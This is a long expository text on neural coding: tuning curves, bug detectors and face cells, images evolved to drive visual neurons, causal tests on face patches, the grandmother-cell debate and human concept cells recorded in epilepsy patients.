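Outside the laboratory, an animal usually faces many possible stimuli rather than two. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, calculated how much a cell's response reduces uncertainty, on average, when all angles are equally likely. With low noise and a bell-shaped curve as wide as the one above, the cell was most informative about stimuli 37° to either side of its peak. With four times as much noise, it was most informative about stimuli at the peak, because almost any stimulus could then produce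 a middling response, but only stimuli near the peak were likely to produce a very high one.

Some real cells are most informative at the peak of their tuning curve, and others on its slope. Butts and Goldman used published measurements of V1 cells, which averaged 39 spikes at the peak. A cell with these average properties was most informative about its preferred angle, while a cell that fired three times as much was slightly more informative about angles on the slope. A wind-sensitive neuron in the cricket was most informative about directions 67° away from its preferred one, but tripling its noise made it most informative about the preferred direction.

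The cricket has four of these neurons, with preferred directions 90° apart. Butts and Goldman calculated what one neuron added to the other three. At the measured noise level, it added most on the slope of its tuning curve, and it added most at the peak only when they made the noise five times larger. A group of neurons averages out some of the noise, which favours the slope. The stimulus a cell signals best therefore depends on the task, the noise and what other cells already signal, and a tuning curve doesn't show any of these.

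### Bug detectors and face cells

To draw a tuning curve, a researcher has to know which property of the stimulus to vary. This is easy for lines but hard for a fly or a face, which has many properties. Lettvin and colleagues considered measuring how the fibres of the frog's optic nerve depend on each property of a moving pattern, but decided it was hopeless. To study curvature alone, they would have had to test at least every arrangement of three spots, moving in many different ways. Instead, they showed the frog a wide range of things and looked for properties shared by those that made a fibre respond.

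Lettvin and colleagues placed the frog in front of a grey metal hemisphere and used magnets to move objects across its inner surface. Most of the fibres fell into four groups. The first responded to sharp edges, whether moving or still, the second only to moving edges, and the third to dimming. The fourth group, which they called "net convexity detectors", were the famous bug detectors.

These fibres responded to small dark objects, about 3° across or less. A straight edge had no effect. A fibre stayed silent when a dark square larger than its receptive field entered edge first, but responded well when the square entered corner first. If a small object stopped inside the field, the fibre kept firing until a tenth of a second of darkness ended the response. The fibre did not respond when Lettvin and colleagues waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog, or when they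 fixed a fly-sized object to the photograph and moved both together. It responded strongly when they moved the object across the photograph.

They wrote that they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers" and asked whether anyone could better describe a system for detecting a bug within reach. (According to Gross's *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (2002), Horace Barlow had already described cells in the frog's retina as bug detectors in 1953, but few people noticed.) Their general rule was to take the quality that excites a fibre most and say that the fibre measures how much of it is present. They thus inferred a cell's function directly from what it responds to most.

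The frog's behaviour gave some support for this step. A frog will starve among motionless insects and will leap at almost any insect-sized thing that moves like one, so the fibres respond to roughly what the frog tries to eat. But they also respond to a plain black disk, and philosophers still argue about whether such a cell stands for bugs or for small dark things. Lettvin and colleagues also recorded from frogs that were lying still, and did not test whether a frog needs these fibres to catch a fly.

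Charles Gross and his colleagues, also at MIT, applied the broader search to monkeys. In papers of 1969 and 1972, they reported cells in the *inferior temporal cortex* that fired selectively to hands and faces. Monkeys need this region, low on the side of the brain, to recognise things by sight. Gross later wrote that the discovery was probably "primed" by the frog work nearby, Hubel and Wiesel's results, the Polish scientist Jerzy Konorski's prediction of such cells, and local talk of grandmother cells. Other laboratories began to confirm the findings about ten years later, so the cells were real, but a team with other expectations might have tried other objects and found other cells.

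Gross noted that even the most selective face cells usually fired, if more weakly, for a variety of faces, and that different cells responded to different aspects of a face. Such a cell may detect faces in general fairly well, but it can't detect one particular face. He also noted that there was little good evidence for cells selective for other things that matter to monkeys, such as fruit and branches. His explanation was that monkeys have a greater need to tell individual faces apart than individual bananas, and that faces are unusually alike. Training could also produce cells highly selective for arbitrary objects, so a cell's preference may reflect what the animal has had to learn.

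### Letting an algorithm choose the picture

A cell's preferred stimulus is the one that drew the strongest response among those researchers tried. According to Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, researchers have traditionally found effective stimuli through a mixture of intuition, earlier studies and luck. They can test only a tiny fraction of the possible images, since even a 100-by-100 grid of black or white pixels allows about 10³⁰¹⁰. Many cells that responded to a picture responded even more strongly to a distorted version of it, which suggests that researchers had missed better stimuli.

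Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, used a cell's firing to guide the search for pictures that excite it. They generated the pictures with an artificial network that had been trained on more than a million photographs and turned lists of 4,096 numbers into images. They started with 40 random textures, showing each to an awake monkey for a tenth of a second while recording from a site in its inferior temporal cortex. A program kept the ten lists whose pictures had produced the most spikes and made 30 new lists by mixing and altering earlier ones, favoring the more successful ones. The monkey then saw the 40 resulting pictures, and the process repeated for up to 250 rounds over one to three hours.

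They ran 46 of these experiments on six monkeys. In 45 of them, the response to the synthetic pictures changed significantly, and the average gain ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second across monkeys. Responses to ordinary comparison pictures changed little. Responses to the best synthetic picture and the best comparison picture differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the synthetic picture drew the stronger response in 24 of these. But the comparison sets contained only about 100 to 2,550 pictures, so some untested photographs might have drawn stronger responses.

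The synthetic pictures were odd. The one for a cell that responded best to photographs of monkeys' faces and bodies was a brown shape with a small pink or brown blob on top, containing dark spots. The pictures for a site in a region that preferred faces repeatedly showed a single black dot on a tan background, which may have been an eye. The picture for another site resembled a member of staff in a protective mask and gown, and photographs of that person drove the site slightly better than the synthetic picture did. "Face cell" reasonably summarizes which familiar objects such cells respond to, but it leaves out much of what drives them.

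These results also cast doubt on the idea that each cell has one preferred stimulus. Repeated searches with the same cell gave pictures that shared some features but not others, and Ponce and colleagues wondered whether a single best picture exists. They also found that changing the pictures' position, size or rotation altered a cell's order of preference less for photographs than for synthetic pictures. How invariant a cell seems can therefore depend on how well the test pictures suit it.

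Another approach is to build a model of the cell and search for its preferred stimulus in the model. In *Inception Loops Discover What Excites Neurons Most Using Deep Predictive Models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) showed 5,100 photographs to each of five mice while recording from more than 2,000 neurons per mouse in V1. Overnight, they trained an artificial network to predict the responses, then adjusted pictures until each model neuron responded as strongly as possible. They did this for 150 neurons per mouse, chosen because their responses were reliable and the network predicted them fairly well. On the following days, they showed these pictures to the mice and recorded from the same neurons.

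The new pictures contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, though the standard account of V1 says that cells there prefer striped patches. Of the 750 neurons, 569 responded more to their new picture than to the picture that a linear filter model recommended. The difference was statistically significant for 228 neurons, and for only 10 did a significant difference favour the linear model's picture. In one mouse, Walker and colleagues also compared the new pictures with the best striped patch for each neuron. The new picture won for 131 of 150 neurons, significantly so for 93, and the striped patch won significantly for 2. The preferred stimulus had therefore been incomplete even in the most thoroughly studied part of the visual cortex. (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo also published a study in 2019 in which they used synthetic pictures to drive neurons in monkeys. It appeared on the same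 day as the paper by Ponce and colleagues, as Williams reported in *Machine Learning Optimizes Images for Stimulating Monkey Neurons*.)

A program that generates pictures has habits of its own, which could influence the result. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, tested this by running two searches at once for the same recording site. One used a generator that tends to make textures, and the other used a generator that makes realistic pictures of objects. They analysed 154 of these paired searches in two monkeys and counted a search as successful if it significantly raised the firing rate:

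| Area | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferior temporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In the inferior temporal cortex, the two generators also ended with very different pictures that evoked about the same firing rates. At one site, the texture generator produced a brown curved surface, and the object generator produced a bird on grass whose neck had a similar curve. A researcher who had used only the object generator might have reported a bird cell. Wang and Ponce conclude that these sites mostly respond to local features that many objects share. Their evidence is statistical and fairly weak. They estimated a map of which parts of each picture mattered to a site, and the median correlation between the two maps for the same site was only 0.13, compared with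 about zero for maps from different sites.

Wang and Ponce also measured tuning curves by starting from the final object picture and changing it gradually in different directions. After successful searches, 52% of the curves with a clear effect were bell-shaped and 12% were ramps that only rose or fell. After unsuccessful searches, 25% were bells and 36% were ramps. The natural explanation is that sampling around a peak produces a bell, while sampling only one side of it produces a ramp. Others have reported ramps for face cells and proposed that these cells measure position along an axis. Some of those ramps might be bells over a wider range of pictures, but Wang and Ponce's experiment doesn't settle this.

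### Stimulating and silencing face cells

Researchers can learn more about what drives a cell by using better stimulus images, but they have to intervene on the cell's activity to test whether the animal uses it. Face-selective cells are good candidates for such tests because many cluster in small patches that an electrode or a drug can reach.

In 2006, Afraz and colleagues had monkeys judge whether noisy pictures showed a face. They found that applying small currents to face-selective sites made the monkeys more likely to choose "face". In 2017, Moeller and colleagues reported that stimulating face patches distorted monkeys' perception of faces and of some other objects, such as apples.

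The experiment in *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior* (2017) silenced cells instead. The researchers injected muscimol, a drug that suppresses neurons, into a single face patch on one side of a monkey's brain, and used imaging to check where it had spread. The monkeys became worse at finding faces. Injections that missed the patch did not have this effect, and the researchers included other kinds of objects to show that the impairment was specific to faces. The impairment is striking because the network has 12 such patches and the monkeys were free to move their eyes to bring a face into the unaffected part of their vision. In a later experiment, *Inactivation of face-selective neurons alters eye movements when free viewing faces* (2024), silencing a face patch in two monkeys changed how they looked at pictures of faces.

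Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy to plan an operation, and these patients can describe what they see when the electrodes stimulate the brain. In 2012 Parvizi and colleagues found that stimulating face-selective sites distorted a patient's view of the faces in front of him. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* (2020) describes stimulation at 52 sites in the fusiform area, on the underside of the brain, 24 of them face-selective. Patients reported distorted faces at only some of the face-selective sites, and never during sham stimulation. The researchers called these reports anecdotal because they could not run a tightly controlled experiment at the bedside. A review, *Intracerebral Electrophysiological Recordings to Understand the Neural Basis of Human Face Recognition* (2023), describes a few patients who suddenly could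 not tell whose face they were looking at during stimulation.

Together, these experiments are strong evidence that activity in face-selective regions affects how monkeys and people see faces. They don't show this for single cells, because a current or a drug affects many neurons at once. The effects also don't always match the cells' preferred stimuli. Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *It is not just the category*, stimulated a patch of a monkey's cortex that responds selectively to bodies. They expected the monkey to choose "body" more often, but stimulation also affected its choices about inanimate objects, and the effect depended on where the choices appeared on the screen. Similarly, Moeller and colleagues found that stimulating face patches affected how monkeys judged apples.

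It can also be unclear which part of the brain is responsible for an effect. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* (2024) reports on a patient with electrodes in several face-selective regions. Stimulating one region made others less selective for faces, including some on the opposite side of the brain. If the patient then fails to recognise a face, the cause may lie in any of these regions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing seems to disturb other circuits that can work without the region once they adjust.

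Hu and colleagues distinguish between showing that a part of a system matters and showing what it does. Suppose silencing a face patch makes a monkey miss faces. The patch might compare each picture with a stored pattern of a face. It might measure the shapes and spacing of facial features while another region makes the decision, or it might only strengthen signals that other regions need. The monkey would miss faces in all three cases. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation a part is supposed to perform and working out what else should change if the account is right, when it should change, and what should stay the same.

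Suppose a researcher could silence all the cells that prefer vertical lines. If the brain treats each cell's firing as a vote for its preferred angle, the animal should have most trouble reporting that a line is vertical. If the brain relies on the steep parts of the tuning curves, the animal should have most trouble telling apart lines tilted about 30° from vertical.

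## The grandmother cell: what the hypothesis says and the arguments about it

The face cells that Gross and his colleagues found in monkeys usually fired for many faces. A neuron that fired for one particular face, however it was lit or turned, would be a *grandmother cell*. Researchers have argued since the 1970s about whether brains contain such neurons. They have often been arguing about different claims, because the term began as a joke and people have since used it in several senses.

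### A joke about a surgeon

Jerry Lettvin, whose team had described the frog's bug detectors, told the joke to his students at MIT. Gross's *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* reprints a version from a letter that Lettvin sent to Horace Barlow in 1995. A neurosurgeon named Akakhi Akakhievitch is convinced that specific cells contain specific ideas. He finds about 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether alive, stuffed, upside down or drawn as a caricature. He then destroys all of these cells in the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*. Portnoy can still remember the blintzes he ate on Thursday nights, but not who cooked them. He understands what a mother is but has lost the idea of his own, and the surgeon moves on to grandmother cells.

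Gross dates the joke to 1967 in his summary and about 1969 in his main text. The later date is more likely because Roth's novel came out in 1969. Gross also writes that the Polish scientist Jerzy Konorski worked out the same idea a few years before Lettvin, and Konorski's book appeared in 1967.

Even in Lettvin's joke, the surgeon removed thousands of cells rather than one. The joke also blurred the distinction between mothers in general and one particular mother, which caused trouble later. The cells responded to any mother, yet removing them erased only Portnoy's idea of his own. According to *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019), few people knew the story before the mid-1990s, so most of those who used the term "grandmother cell" knew little more than the name.

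William James had proposed a more extreme idea in 1890, a "pontifical" cell to which a person's consciousness is attached and which all the other cells influence. This cell would deal with everything the person is aware of, whereas a grandmother cell would deal with only one thing, so a brain could have a different one for each thing its owner knows. Sherrington, the physiologist who introduced the receptive field, rejected James's idea in 1940 in favour of a "million-fold democracy" of cells.

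Konorski made his proposal seriously, predicting single "gnostic" neurons for things such as faces, hands, emotional expressions and places, grouped by kind into "gnostic fields". Gross traces the idea to three lines of research. Hubel and Wiesel had found that cells further along the visual pathway prefer more complex patterns, and Konorski supposed that this trend continued until single cells stood for whole objects. Other researchers had shown that monkeys with damage to the inferior temporal cortex had trouble telling things apart by sight. Some people with brain damage also lose the ability to recognise one kind of thing, such as faces, and Konorski thought they had lost a gnostic field. He placed the field for faces in the lower part of the temporal lobe, which fits later findings well. For at least ten years, almost everyone who cited his book cited its chapters on learning rather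 than this proposal.

Barlow took a middle position in a 1972 paper that proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception. He argued that the activity of single neurons could explain perception, and that each high-level neuron stands for something about as complex as what a word describes. But he thought that what a person sees has too many aspects for one cell to represent, so a small number of cells must represent it together. He called them "cardinal" cells because the church has more cardinals than popes. Barlow later became more favorable to the term "grandmother cell". Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, quotes him as writing in 2009 that grandmother cells exist and that researchers could by then record from them reliably.

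Most of his colleagues disagreed. Hubel and Wiesel wrote in 1979 that they doubted such a cell existed but had no good alternative to offer. Textbooks often presented the grandmother cell as an obviously wrong theory, in contrast to the idea that the brain identifies things by patterns of activity over many neurons.

### Four claims under one name

Someone who says that the brain contains grandmother cells could mean any of these:

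- Exactly one neuron stands for each thing.
- Many interchangeable neurons stand for each thing.
- A neuron fires for one thing and for nothing else.
- An observer can tell whether a thing is present from one neuron's activity, without looking at any other neuron.

Suppose a woman has a neuron that fires about 30 times a second when she looks at her neighbour Ahmed, whatever he is wearing. It fires about 12 times a second for his brother, who resembles him, and about twice a second for everyone and everything else. Five hundred of her other neurons behave the same way.

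This neuron is not the only one for Ahmed, but it fits the claim about many interchangeable neurons. It also fires for his brother, so it doesn't fire for Ahmed alone. An observer could still interpret it without looking at the other neurons. Suppose its spike counts vary like counts of independent random events, and the observer says "Ahmed" whenever it fires at least 20 times in a second. She will recognise Ahmed about 98% of the time and mistake his brother for him about 2% of the time. So the neuron is a grandmother cell in two of the four senses.

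Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol and probably the best-known defender of grandmother cells, argued in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009) that a neuron codes for one familiar thing, that it does not directly contribute to representing anything else, and that an observer can interpret it without looking at other neurons. He calls this *localist* coding. It differs from the claim that each thing has exactly one neuron, which almost nobody defends. In his view, a neuron may respond to several things while coding for only one of them. For example, a neuron that codes for Ahmed may also fire for his brother only because the two men look alike.

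This makes it hard to say whether Ahmed's neuron meets Bowers's definition. If the neuron has no effect on the rest of the woman's brain when it fires fewer than 20 times a second, it codes only for Ahmed. If other areas use 12 spikes as evidence that the brother is there, it helps to represent both men. A researcher could not tell the two cases apart by recording from the neuron, because its activity would be identical in both.

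Researchers also disagree about what a grandmother cell should represent. Gross writes that the cell was originally supposed to respond through several senses, but that people came to use the term mostly for sight. Roy's strict definition requires a response to a concept across the senses, so Ahmed's neuron would not qualify if it didn't fire when the woman heard his voice. Roy then loosens the definition to include cells that respond through one sense to a whole category, such as animals or houses, and counts cells in the mouse hippocampus that fire when the mouse sees a nest. The psychologist Max Coltheart would exclude these category cells. In a comment on Bowers's blog, he pointed out that your grandmother is an individual and not a category, and that a cell for any category, however narrow, is by definition not a grandmother cell. Roy can therefore find plenty of evidence in experiments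 that Coltheart would consider irrelevant.

### Whether there are enough neurons

The most familiar objection to grandmother cells is that the brain would run out of neurons. A person can tell apart far more possible faces, objects and scenes than she has neurons, so the brain cannot give each one its own neuron and must use some other code.

Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, accepts that there are too many possible things for each to have its own neuron, but says the hypothesis covers only things that a person already knows well. He mainly criticizes a 2017 study by Chang and Tsao, who recorded from face cells in monkeys and found that about 200 cells together could identify a face. They concluded that single face cells do not encode individual faces, and Tsao remarked in an interview that nobody has 6 billion face cells for the 6 billion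 people on earth. But the monkeys did not know the humans whose faces they were shown, and Bowers replied that no theory predicts a monkey neuron dedicated to a human stranger. Bowers, Martin and Gale make the same criticism of other research in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*.

This is a good answer to the objection about numbers, and Bowers had limited the claim in this way well before 2017. But this limit also means that grandmother cells can't explain how people see strangers, or how they see a familiar face in enough detail to notice a new haircut, so the brain must have another code for that.

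Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, agree that the brain needs two codes. The neurons that supply a memory system have to represent anything a person might meet, including things they have never seen. If each neuron is either on or off and stands for one thing, 100 neurons can represent only 100 things, though they can form 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, different patterns. Collins and Jin conclude that the input to the memory system must be a distributed code.

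Recognising a familiar person is different, because the brain also has to store what it knows about her. It stores this in *synapses*, the connections between neurons. Collins and Jin estimate that a synapse holds about one bit of usable information and that a neuron has about 10,000 synapses. Someone who remembers *R* things, with *A* bits of information about each, therefore needs about *R* × *A* synapses, or

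*R* × *A* / 10,000 neurons.

If she knows 5,000 people and stores 10,000 bits about each, she needs 50 million synapses, which is 5,000 neurons' worth. That is one neuron per person, so giving each person a dedicated neuron requires no extra neurons. The result depends on how much she knows about each person. With only 1,000 bits per person, she needs 500 neurons' worth of synapses. Having 5,000 dedicated neurons would then be ten times as many as storage requires, and sharing them between people would save many neurons.

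Collins and Jin also compared two computer models of memory. Hopfield's model spreads each memory over the connections among 1,000 model neurons, and its recall deteriorates at about 250 memories. The model by Baum, Moody and Wilczek gives each memory its own neuron. With 1,500 neurons and about as many connections as Hopfield's model, it could store 500 memories and complete a partial memory just as well. But Hopfield's model used only about a twentieth of the theoretical capacity of its connections, so a better distributed model might store as many. The comparison answers the objection by showing that dedicated neurons need not be wasteful, but it gives no reason to think that the brain uses them.

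### Toast and tulips

*Psychological Review* published Bowers's paper in 2009 and two replies to it in 2010. In one of them, *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland defended *parallel distributed processing*, the theory Bowers had attacked. This theory treats the mind as a large network of simple units that stores knowledge in the strengths of the connections between them.

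Their main argument concerns the piece of toast that Bowers presumably had for breakfast on 28 February 2009. He had never seen that piece before, so he can't have recognised it as toast with a neuron dedicated to it. A defender of grandmother cells therefore has to say that the neuron stands for toast in general. But people can also notice what bread the toast is made from, how brown it is and what is spread on it, when these differences matter. If the defender adds a neuron for each variety, people can still notice finer differences within each one.

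The defender could instead assign a neuron to every piece of toast Bowers has eaten and suppose that many of these neurons respond together to a new piece. But then his knowledge of toast would be spread over many neurons, which the defender set out to deny. Plaut and McClelland think distributed codes avoid the problem. Similar things produce overlapping patterns of activity, so what people know about one piece of toast carries over to the next, and they can learn to make the patterns more distinct when a difference matters.

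They also mentioned a tulip on McClelland's dining table. Bowers replied that McClelland needs a neuron for that tulip only if he can tell it apart from other tulips. If he can't, a neuron for tulips in general is enough, and his perception of this one's particular look may come from the neurons active at all levels of his visual system.

Bowers's reply is consistent, but his tulip neuron explains only how McClelland knows that the flower is a tulip, while a pattern over many other neurons explains almost everything else he sees in it. The reply also requires a supply of uncommitted neurons, since McClelland might one day learn to recognise this particular tulip. Collins and Jin suggest that newly formed neurons in the hippocampus might encode new memories, but they concede that the brain may make too few of them.

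Plaut and McClelland also questioned whether a neuron can be localist in itself. They used a computer model of reading that McClelland helped build in 1981, which has one set of units for letters in each position and another for words. The unit for an initial *t* stands for one letter, so it is localist with respect to letters. But it is active for *time*, *tree* and every other word that begins with *t*, and the model identifies a word only from several letter units together, so the unit is part of a distributed code with respect to words. A researcher who calls a neuron localist therefore has to say which set of things it is localist with respect to.

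The model also shows why recordings can mislead. When the input is *blur*, the unit for *blue* becomes partly active as well, so someone recording from the word units might conclude that the code is distributed. Yet removing the unit for *time* leaves the model unable to recognize *time* as a word, because its knowledge of each word depends on one unit even though its activity is spread over several. Plaut and McClelland suspect that Bowers's phrase "codes for" refers to where the brain stores knowledge, which recordings of activity do not show directly.

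Critics of the hypothesis were also unconvinced by the recordings. In a 1992 study of 850 neurons in monkeys' temporal lobes, Young and Yamane found one that responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. It may have responded to a feature of the face that the other faces in the set lacked. A defender of grandmother cells might reply that the other 849 neurons were for faces the monkeys had not been shown, but the selective neuron might also have responded to some of those faces.

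The other reply came from Quian Quiroga and Kreiman, who record from human neurons. In *Measuring sparseness in the brain* (2010), they argued that grandmother cells, localist codes and distributed codes lie on a continuum and are hard to tell apart in real data. They proposed describing codes by how *sparse* they are. Roughly, a code is sparse if few neurons respond to each thing and each neuron responds to few things. They also doubted that the whole brain uses one code, and thought that the first sensory areas probably use distributed codes and that higher areas use sparser ones that depend less on how a thing looks.

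Sparseness is much easier to measure than whether a neuron "codes for" something, but it doesn't answer Bowers's question. Suppose one neuron responds to two pictures out of a hundred, both of Ahmed, and another responds to one picture of Ahmed and one of a teapot. They are equally sparse, but only the first looks like a grandmother cell. Plaut and McClelland therefore proposed a second measure, *perplexity*, which describes how unrelated the things that activate a neuron are. With both measures, a researcher can at least describe a neuron's responses without first deciding whether to call it a grandmother cell.

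### Losing the cells and using them

Neurons die, but people don't suddenly stop recognising their grandmothers as a result. This would be a serious objection to the grandmother cell hypothesis if only one neuron represented each grandmother, but if many interchangeable neurons did, losing a few would make no difference.

Another old worry is that a grandmother cell would need somebody inside the brain to read it. Gross describes such cells as a case of *labelled lines*, in which the meaning of a neuron's activity depends on its connections. Johannes Müller had generalised this idea to all the senses in 1838, arguing that a given type of nerve produces the same type of experience no matter what excites it. On this view, a grandmother cell needs no reader beyond the neurons it connects to, such as those that help someone say their grandmother's name. Collins and Jin count this as an advantage,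 because these neurons could take their input from one cell instead of interpreting a pattern.

This reply assumes that the cell has such connections and that they matter. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, accept that there may be neurons that fire only for one's grandmother, but doubt that they help anyone to recognise her. They imagine a machine that takes a customer's weight, blood sugar and other measurements and serves pie, salad, noodles or steak. It also has a light that turns red for pie, green for salad, and so on. An observer can tell from the light what the customer will get, but disconnecting it would not change the meal. Similarly, a grandmother cell's firing could indicate that a person has recognised their grandmother without helping them to do so.

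Thomas and French describe three ways in which such cells could be wired:

- They could be a dead end, with no connections to the neurons that produce behaviour.
- They could be a bottleneck that nearly all the relevant signals pass through. Losing them would then stop someone from recognising her grandmother but affect nothing else.
- They could connect to the neurons that produce behaviour alongside many less selective neurons. Losing them would then make little or no difference.

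They consider the third most likely. Their first evidence is a study of monkeys that had learned to tell pictures of trees from pictures of other things. Vogels had recorded from 219 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, and in 2002 Thomas and colleagues trained a program to tell from these recordings whether the monkey had seen a tree. It was right 83% of the time. Leaving out 57 neurons that responded only to trees or only to other things did not significantly reduce its accuracy, but leaving out 49 that responded to both and preferred one reduced it a lot.

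This result is weaker evidence about grandmother cells than Thomas and French suggest. They removed the neurons only from their analysis, so they learned what their program could do without them, not what the monkey could do. Also, none of the selective neurons responded to all the trees or to all the other things. A neuron that fires for only some trees is not a grandmother cell for trees, and a program that relied on a few such neurons would probably do badly.

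Their second argument is that if recognising someone depended on grandmother cells, brain damage should occasionally leave a patient unable to recognise one familiar person but still able to recognise everyone else. Thomas and French found no such case. In a 2003 review of 79 case studies, most patients had lost their knowledge of living things, some had more trouble with fruit and vegetables or with animals, and none had lost just one familiar thing. Having many copies of the cell would not necessarily prevent such a loss, because neurons with similar preferences tend to sit close together. Thomas and French expect the small areas of damage in early Alzheimer's disease to sometimes destroy all the copies.

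The lack of cases is only weak evidence against a bottleneck. If neurons that respond to similar things sit together, the neurons for one's grandmother are probably next to neurons for similar people, and even a small injury would impair recognition of several people at once. In the hippocampus, as Rey and colleagues noted, neighbouring neurons respond to unrelated things, so the copies may be too scattered for one injury to destroy them all. A doctor might also attribute a patient's failure to recognise one person to ordinary forgetfulness.

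Thomas and French are right, however, that nobody had shown that grandmother cells affect behaviour. The direct test, as in Lettvin's joke, would be to silence only the cells for one person and then ask the patient about that person.

### Whether the idea failed

Barwich, a philosopher and historian of science, considers the grandmother cell a failed idea, although nobody has disproved it. Many scientific terms begin as metaphors and later get a fixed meaning that researchers can connect to experiments. She argues that this never happened to the grandmother cell. Nobody settled whether it should respond only to sight or also to voices and smells, whether it stands for one's own grandmother or any grandmother, or how it would keep responding to someone who has changed a great deal over the years.

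Barwich thinks this vagueness did harm, because it led people to see every highly selective neuron as evidence that signals converge step by step, from edges to shapes to objects, until a single cell stands for a person. But a neuron might also become selective through association. If someone often encounters a face, a name and a television programme together, a small group of neurons may come to respond to all three without being the last stage of a visual hierarchy. She prefers to describe such neurons as part of a sparse code. She also objects that defenders of the grandmother cell, especially Roy, keep changing the definition to fit new findings.

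Roy (2020), in a commentary also titled *The Value of Failure in Science*, replied that the idea of a grandmother cell involved association from the beginning. Gross had written that the cell was originally supposed to respond through several senses, and a neuron can respond to both a face and a voice only if the brain has learned to connect them. Roy concluded that grandmother cells are the same as the *concept cells* that researchers have since reported in people, so any argument against one applies to the other.

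Roy has a point about association, and Konorski's work also makes Barwich's contrast less clear. She separates Konorski's gnostic units from grandmother cells and links them to sparse coding, but according to Gross, Konorski arrived at them by extending Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy. Roy is less convincing when he claims that a neuron whose activity has a meaning by itself can't be part of a code spread over a population. The observer in the earlier example could recognise Ahmed from one neuron even if the woman's brain always combined it with many others.

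Barwich's charge of vagueness is fair to the term as most people used it, but less fair to Bowers's version. Bowers says which things the hypothesis covers, and he notes that Konorski and others had limited it to familiar things long before him. But it remains unclear what he means by "codes for", as Plaut and McClelland complained. If he means that recognising a person depends on particular neurons that do nothing else, researchers could in principle prove him wrong by silencing those neurons.

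Even if the idea held research back in some ways, it also seems to have been useful, since Gross thought it had probably helped his team notice face cells.

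## What recordings from human neurons show

Researchers rarely record single neurons in people, and nearly all the recordings of very selective cells come from patients with epilepsy. Drugs do not control these patients' seizures, and noninvasive methods have not shown where the seizures begin. Surgeons therefore place thin electrodes deep in the brain for about 7 to 10 days to find the source, so that they can remove as little tissue as possible. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, describe how this lets researchers record single neurons. The tip of each electrode can carry a bundle of very fine wires, usually eight for recording and one for reference.

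The arrangement limits what researchers can sample. Surgeons choose the electrode sites on medical grounds alone, and most of the recordings come from the *medial temporal lobe*, which includes the hippocampus, the amygdala and the cortex next to them. Brain scans can't show which part of the hippocampus a wire has reached. A session often lasts about half an hour, enough for roughly a hundred pictures. Researchers favour pictures of people and places the patient knows well because these tend to produce more responses.

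### Jennifer Aniston and the Sydney Opera House

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues showed eight patients pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. Each patient saw about 94 pictures in the morning. Later that day, the researchers showed the patient three to eight different views of each thing whose picture had made a unit respond. Each picture appeared six times, for one second at a time.

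The later sessions yielded recordings from 993 units, 343 single neurons and 650 multi-units. A unit counted as responding to a picture only if it fired at least two spikes between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared and its firing rose more than five standard deviations above its resting average. By this standard, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and these units responded on average to only 2.8% of the pictures.

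One unit in the left hippocampus fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and was almost silent for most of the other 80 pictures. A unit in another patient fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the written words "Halle Berry". It did not fire for other people dressed as Catwoman. A multi-unit in the hippocampus responded to the Sydney Opera House, to its written name and also to the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the response matched what the patient took the building to be. (The two buildings presumably looked alike to the patient, so the mistake doesn't rule out a visual explanation, but the response to the name is harder to explain that way.)

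To test for invariance, Quian Quiroga and colleagues measured how well a unit's spike count separated pictures of one person or thing from all the other pictures. A score of 1 means some threshold separates them perfectly, and 0.5 means the count does no better than chance. They called a unit invariant if its score was higher than the scores for 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 were invariant, with a median score of 0.94. Of these, 38 responded to people, 6 to landmarks, 5 to animals and 2 to food.

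Researchers now call such neurons *concept cells*, though they don't all apply the same standard. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) use the term only for a unit that responds to exactly one of the pictures and to the written name of what it shows. Of the 1,415 units they recorded, 314 responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of those also responded to the written name. In the 2005 experiment, 8 of the 132 responsive units responded to both a person or thing and its name.

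Quian Quiroga and colleagues gave three reasons for not claiming that each neuron coded for one thing:

- Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. (Six of the eight were multi-units, so some may have been two cells.)
- They had tried only a tiny part of the range of things a patient might recognise.
- They had found pictures that drove these cells in a very short time, which suggests that each cell responds to more than one thing.

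Even the famous Aniston unit does not fit the version of the grandmother cell hypothesis in which a neuron fires for only one thing. It did not respond to pictures of Aniston with her then husband, Brad Pitt, and according to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* it did respond to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. The results fit better with the version in which an observer can interpret one neuron without looking at the others, at least when choosing among the pictures in the experiment.

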